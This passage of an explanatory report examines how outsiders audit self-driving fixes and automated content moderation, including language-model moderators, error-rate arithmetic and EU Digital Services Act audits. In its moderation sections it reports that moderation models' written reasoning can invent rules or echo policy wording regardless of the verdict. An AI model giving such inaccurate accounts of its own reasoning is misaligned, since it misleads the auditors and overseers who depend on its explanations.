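This is good evidence that the car would no longer have hit her in that situation, but weaker evidence that the general problem was gone. Uber ran the test itself, on a single recording whose correct answer everybody knew, and the new software contained other changes too. The old version never recognised her as a pedestrian, so the improvement came partly from better perception, not just the repaired rules. A stricter check would have used many crossings that the developers had not seen, with pedestrians wearing different clothes and pushing different objects in varied lighting.

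Uber also reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But when it returned to public roads in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so those tests provide little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

Waymo's June 2026 recall, over cars that drove past closed ramps, poses the same problem for a system that relies much more on learning. The fault was fairly easy to find because the cars ended up where they should not have been. Engineers could train the network on more closed ramps, add a readable rule that forbids entry when the car detects a barrier, or keep cars off the affected roads. An auditor could verify in minutes that the cars stayed off those roads, using a map and their location records, but a rule would still depend on the car detecting the barrier.

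Retraining needs the most checking. Replaying the original incidents would show whether the new network handles those ramps, but it might have learned their details and still fail at a ramp with different signs. To be 95% confident that the cars now wrongly enter fewer than one closed ramp in a thousand, an auditor would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake, by the 3/n rule. Most of those would have to be simulated, so the auditor would also need to trust the simulator. The auditor should also rerun tests that the previous version passed, in case retraining made something else worse.

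### Two redacted crashes and a sealed review

All of this checking depends on information that companies may be allowed to keep secret. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes in the United States, and other vehicles hit them. Both drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the federal regulator.

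One Tesla stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of October 6, and a truck knocked it into another truck. Another Tesla stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on October 31, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Tesla's reports list a driver assistance system as verified to be engaged in both crashes, with the car at 0 mph. In the public copies, Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version, and the field about where the system was designed to operate, classifying all three as confidential business information.

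These crashes do not show that the software stopped the cars, since a driver might have braked or something might have been wrong with the car. But the redactions remove much of the information outsiders would need to determine the cause. Without the description, they cannot begin a timeline like the one for Tempe. Without the software version, they cannot tell whether both cars were running the same program or whether Tesla has since replaced it. Without the operating-area field, they cannot tell whether the system was being used where Tesla intended.

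The NTSB published the version number of Uber's software, 2018.071.3p1, along with the system's labels, predictions and braking limits. The system was a proprietary prototype, so commercial secrecy evidently doesn't rule out a detailed public account.

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and, at Tesla's request, sealed its safety review as a commercial secret. The approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, not the June 2026 rules for fully automated cars. A person must therefore supervise the car and remains responsible for it. As of early September, an EU-wide vote on the system was expected in October.

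The Dutch review may have been excellent. Outsiders know that the system passed, but not which claims the authority checked, how much access it had to the network, what tests it ran, or whether it considered cars that stop on motorways for no apparent reason. The authority could publish most of that without revealing any weights or code.

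## Content moderation: what audits of removals establish

Serious crashes are rare, but large platforms remove posts all the time, so someone auditing moderation has plenty of cases. The hard parts are deciding which removals were mistakes and finding the violations that the platform left up.

### Four tools and how far an auditor can read them

*Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar) points out that software that compares uploads with a database of known files needs a different audit from software that judges posts by content and context. Keyword rules and language models that follow a written policy raise further problems.

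| Tool | What an auditor can read | What the auditor still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known files | The list of fingerprints and how close a match must be | How often altered copies escape and unrelated files match |
| Keyword rules | The whole rule | How often a listed word is harmless in context |
| Trained classifier | The score and threshold for each post | Nearly everything about how it judges posts |
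| Language model with a written policy | The policy and any reasoning the model writes | Whether the verdicts follow the policy |

An auditor can test file matching by cropping, compressing or recolouring listed files and counting how many of the altered copies the software still catches. Checking whether each file belongs on the list is a separate task, which is harder when the files are illegal to possess. If someone lists a lawful news photograph by mistake, the software will remove copies of it and still score well on the matching test.

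Keyword rules are the easiest to audit. An auditor can run the list over a month of posts, count every match and see which word caused it. TSPA mentions the French town of Bitche, whose name software built for English can flag as profanity, and the "Scunthorpe problem", in which a harmless name contains a banned string. Anyone who reads the rule can understand these mistakes, but preventing them all with a better word list is much harder.

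A trained classifier can be right for a bad reason. In an example from TSPA, a spam filter learns to rely heavily on the format of the biggest spammer's email addresses. The filter will do well in tests until the spammer changes the format. Classifiers can also reinforce their own errors. If one wrongly rates a group's posts as risky, reviewers look at more of those posts, and their decisions become training data for the next version.

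A platform that moderates with a language model can write its policy in ordinary sentences and change a rule by editing one. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that take a policy and a post, write out some reasoning, and give a verdict. These models are still black boxes, although everyone can read the policy they apply.

### Does the model apply the policy as written?

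In the tests reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict under every policy matched the reference label. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, although OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that can "reliably interpret and enforce" a platform's policies.

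This is a strict measure. On a test with five policies, a model that was right about each one 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). The result is compatible with fairly good performance on each policy, but platforms do enforce many policies at once.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the language model that applies a written policy. Running the language model on all content also takes too much computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version examines. If a small classifier overlooks a violation, the language model never examines it, and an auditor who tests only the language model will not find the mistake. The language model's reasoning can also mislead an auditor, as OpenAI warns that it may include invented content, such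 as rules that differ from the policy supplied.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. They used 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Meta's published definition of hate for Llama Guard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur within a community does neither, so under that definition Llama Guard should not flag it. It often flagged such posts anyway, in much the same categories as the derogatory ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

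Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved four systems and made two worse. For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to general leniency, although the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the sentence also worked partly as intended.

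The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which repeated the wording of the definitions whichever way the models decided. In explanations of why a use of one slur was derogatory, the most characteristic term became "reclamatory", a word from the new instructions. Someone who read only the explanations might conclude that the models were carefully applying the definitions. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

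Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) report in *Alignment Inertia* that models often keep their first verdict when given a policy that conflicts with it. They asked two small open models whether to remove each of 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset, first without a policy and then under a looser or stricter one. In the cases the researchers counted as conflicts, the models kept their first verdict 27% to 52% of the time.

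That range probably overstates how often the models disobeyed. The test apparently treated every post a model had first chosen to remove as a conflict with the looser policy, but that policy still banned explicit dehumanisation, so some of those removals were correct. The test of the stricter policy has a similar problem. After further training on that policy, one model changed its verdict on at least 75% of the hateful and offensive posts it had first allowed, but on only 5% of those that labellers had called neither. The policy presumably required it to leave those posts up.

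There is better evidence that written rules do affect verdicts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky in increasing detail. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought it closer to the share that people flagged. Two open models with the same full policy usually agreed. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, so one might flag a post as rude while the other cited an exception and left it up. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's has more than 26,000, which leaves even more room for models to cite different rules.

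*Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor differences in how a policy is worded or presented can change decisions on the same content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that instructions do not guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

An auditor can check whether a rule has any effect by editing it. If the policy makes an exception for news reports about violence, the auditor can delete the exception and rerun the system on the posts it covers. If the verdicts stay the same, the exception had no effect on them. The auditor can then restore the exception in different words with the same meaning and check that the verdicts don't change.

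### How half of all removals can be wrong

Suppose users publish a billion posts, and 0.1% of them break the rules. A classifier flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the other posts, and the platform removes every flagged post.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900,000 | 999,000 | 1,899,000 |
| Left up | 100,000 | 998,001,000 | 998,101,000 |

Only 47% of the removals are correct, even though the classifier's decisions are correct for 99.89% of all posts. Removing nothing would be correct for 99.9% of posts. Acceptable posts outnumber violations by 999 to one, so a tiny error rate among them produces more wrongful removals than correct ones. If 1% of posts broke the rules instead of 0.1%, about 90% of the same classifier's removals would be correct.

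Researchers call the share of removals that are correct precision, and the share of violations that the platform removes recall. In this example, precision is 47% and recall is 90%. An auditor can estimate precision quite cheaply by drawing 1,000 removals at random and having people judge them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.474 × 0.526 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points either way. The margin would be practically the same if the platform had removed 20 million posts instead of two million. But it grows quickly for smaller groups. If only 50 of the sampled posts are in Danish, the estimate for Danish could be off by about 14 points.

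An audit of removals requires the platform to keep the removed posts and let the auditor choose the sample. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for that sample, because the people who appeal are not a random selection of those whose posts were removed. A low reversal rate might mean that the platform makes few mistakes, or that it reviews appeals badly.

### Finding the violations that stayed up

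Recall is much harder to estimate. About one in 10,000 of the posts left up breaks the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no violations. By the 3/n rule, a sample with none would still be consistent with a violation rate as high as 0.3%. That rate would mean nearly three million missed violations and a recall of 23%. Reviewers would have to judge a million posts to find about 100 missed violations, which would be enough to estimate the total number missed with a margin of roughly 20%.

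Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If they mislabel one acceptable post in a thousand as a violation, they will report about 1,000 false violations alongside the 100 real ones. The same error rate would hardly affect the estimate of precision.

The study of Bluesky suggests that its moderation system missed most violations, but the sample contained too few violations to support a precise figure. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random, and their labellers found violations in about 27 of them (2.7%). They put the system's recall at 0.12, or about three of those 27 posts, but the true recall could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. They also report that Bluesky flagged 0.6% of the sample, which would imply a recall of about 22% if every flag was correct.

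The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of acceptable posts. On a platform where only 0.1% of posts broke the rules, a model with the same error rates would be correct in only about 4% of its flags. A model that does well on one platform could therefore be useless for automatic removal on another where violations are rarer.

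Majumdar and colleagues also had labellers review 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that closely resembled posts it had. The labellers judged 34.6% of them to be violations, which is good evidence that Bluesky missed many violations. But because the researchers chose posts that resembled known cases, the result doesn't show what share of all violations Bluesky missed.

With access to the classifier's scores, reviewers could estimate the number of missed violations by judging fewer posts. Suppose that 90% of the missed violations in the billion-post example are among the 1% of remaining posts with the highest scores. Reviewers could then find about 100 of them by judging some 11,000 posts from that group. They would still need to sample the other 99% to look for any violations that the classifier scored as harmless.

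### Whose judgment counts as correct?

All these figures assume that reviewers know which posts break the rules. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. The usual measure of how well labellers agree is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree about 90% of posts and would agree about 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. The two researchers reached 0.813, which is high, but they were colleagues working on the same project. They judged that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful were acceptable. Some of those labels were probably Bluesky's mistakes, and others may reflect the detailed rules that its human moderators use, which Bluesky does not publish.

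People with different backgrounds may apply the same policy differently. TSPA notes that platforms often employ reviewers in a few large centres, chosen partly for cost and available languages, which can bias decisions towards the views common in those places.

For reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang compared each system's verdicts with the majority view of community members. Overall agreement ranged from a κ of −0.10, slightly worse than random, to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities. The labellers had been told to assume that the author belonged to the community, which many posts don't reveal. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information, which a more capable model would not necessarily fix. A platform could give the model more context, such as the author's earlier posts, but this would mean using personal data to infer the author's race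 or sexuality.

An auditor can partly address this by reporting results under more than one standard. If 47% of removals are correct according to the platform's trained reviewers and 35% according to members of the affected community, both figures are informative, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

### The same training, a different verdict

Even when labellers agree, the choice of classifier can be arbitrary. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same language model 40 times on the same data to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. On a large dataset, 34% of statements received conflicting verdicts from these 35 versions.

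The versions belong to a Rashomon set, but nobody can read them to see how they differ. They conflicted on 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements. Gomez and colleagues compare the result to a judge who flips a coin, because a post that the platform removed could have stayed up with a different random seed.

The 34% figure should be read with caution because it counts a conflict even when only one version differs from the rest. If 34 versions remove a post and one leaves it up, two versions picked at random will disagree about it only 6% of the time. If the versions split 18 to 17, two picked at random will disagree 51% of the time. Several of the datasets were also designed to be difficult for software, but hard cases don't fully explain the conflicts, because the versions sometimes disagreed about statements on which human labellers were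 unanimous.

An auditor who examines only the deployed classifier cannot detect this, even with full access to its weights. The auditor would have to train other versions or get them from the company. A platform could reduce the problem by training several versions and sending the posts they disagree on to human reviewers. This would cost more, and it would work only if the reviewers were less arbitrary than the software.

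### Seven systems on the same sentences

Differences between companies' products can be larger. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools and four general language models. Most sentences combined a group with a hateful phrase, and some added a call for harm. The researchers used the same phrases for every group, so they could see how each system's scores depended on the group.

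On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's tool averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. The systems' scores differed less for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender than for those about education, class and special interests.

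These averages don't show how many posts the systems would treat differently. A score of 0.6 might lead to removal on one system but not another, and a platform can adjust its threshold. Artificial sentences also lack the context that makes real posts hard to judge. The results for slurs in friendly sentences are easier to interpret. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated a sentence of the form "All [slur] are great people" as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to its positive meaning. Either approach is defensible, but a platform that buys one of these systems adopts its approach, perhaps without knowing it.

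The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also disagree. In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the same complete policy, yet 55% of Gemini's flags on random posts were correct and only 31% of GPT-5.6's were. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that even one model's moderation of a single topic could vary over time. If a platform rents a model that another company updates, an audit may not describe the system running a few months later.

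### Europe's experiment with compulsory audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest trial of compulsory auditing for content moderation. It combines several kinds of disclosure, and its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement identifies the law or platform rule that the post allegedly broke, the facts behind the decision, and whether software found the post or made the decision. All but the smallest platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

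Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partially followed the database's structure, that the structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report, and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X's entries had the most inconsistencies.

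Even with better entries, researchers could not tell how many removals were mistakes, because the database does not contain the removed posts. They can count how often a platform cites its rule on hate speech but cannot check whether the posts were hateful. Posts that stay up generate no statements, so the database contains nothing about missed violations either. If a platform's removals fall by half, its users may be behaving better, or the platform may have raised its threshold for removing posts.

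Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The reported figure depends heavily on which error rate a platform chooses. The classifier in the billion-post example wrongly removes 0.1% of acceptable posts and misses 10% of violations, and 53% of its removals are mistakes. A platform could truthfully publish only the first of these figures.

The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes it negative. A negative opinion therefore doesn't distinguish a platform that failed one obligation from a platform that failed most of them. Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. In the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors declined to give conclusions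 on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An independent opinion would probably have been most useful on those obligations.

Many of the Act's obligations also concern procedures. An auditor doesn't need to estimate what share of removals were correct to confirm that users receive statements of reasons and can appeal. A platform could do well on such an audit and still remove as many acceptable posts as harmful ones.

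Bloch-Wehba and colleagues give an earlier example of a weak audit. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to undergo independent audits of how it oversaw the security practices of outside app developers. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, cited in its report only policies that Facebook had already published. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues argue that useful audits need independence, access, publicity, and enough money and expertise. The European audits are public, and the Act gives auditors a right to the data they need. Their independence is less secure because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, although the Act restricts what other business the two can do together.

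Researchers may eventually learn more than the auditors. The Act entitles qualified researchers to data that is already public on the largest platforms. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data, if they need it to study risks to society. A team could ask for a random sample of removed posts and label them to estimate precision, which can't be estimated from the database.

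The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' use of public data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. The fine on X did not depend on whether X had removed the right posts. It is much easier to prove that an archive lacks required information than that a classifier misjudges irony, so regulators may well keep focusing on disclosure.

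### Does disclosure help people evade the rules?

Platforms often say, as Twitter did in 2023, that they must keep details secret because spammers and abusers would exploit them. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy offers limited protection. TSPA describes an Arabic-language campaign on Twitter that promoted Viagra and weight-loss products. The spammers didn't need to see any code. They posted large amounts of high-quality content containing elements of their spam, which weakened the classifier's association between those elements and spam.

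Some legal scholars reply that disclosure helps people cheat only if the system relies on an imperfect sign of what it is meant to detect, people can easily change that sign, and changing it does not make them more deserving of a favourable decision. A list of banned words meets these conditions, because someone can replace a letter with a digit and keep the insult. The written policy mostly does not meet them, because someone who rewrites a post to comply with it has done what the platform wanted, though others will look for insults that the wording fails to cover. Disclosing that 53% of a filter's removals are wrong does not help anyone get past it.

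These scholars propose disclosing information in stages and to different audiences. A company would first publish its error rates and how its decisions affect different groups. If the errors were unusually lopsided, or fell far more heavily on one group, the company would have to justify the pattern. If it could not, it would have to reveal more, such as where its training data came from. Details that people could exploit might go only to an auditor, a regulator or a court, under a duty of confidentiality. The banned words and exact thresholds might never become public.

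This is a good answer to the claim that any disclosure would ruin a filter. It also shows that the risk of evasion is a weak reason to withhold error rates. But moderation is a harder case than lending or hiring, where a person applies only occasionally. A spammer can try thousands of variations in an hour and see which ones survive, so platforms have good reason to restrict more of the details. The public then has to rely on intermediaries with their own interests, such as an auditor that is paid by the platform and may want to be hired again.

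Starting with error rates also assumes that companies can measure them. The scholars answer that a missing error rate is itself a warning sign. That is fair for wrongful removals, since a team could judge 1,000 posts in about a week. It is less fair for missed violations, since measuring them could require a million judgments, and for differences between groups, since platforms often don't know their users' race or religion and many people would not want them to find out. Regulators could reasonably require every large platform to report the precision of its removals, broken down by language and rule, and reserve the laborious search for missed posts for the most dangerous categories, such as credible death threats.
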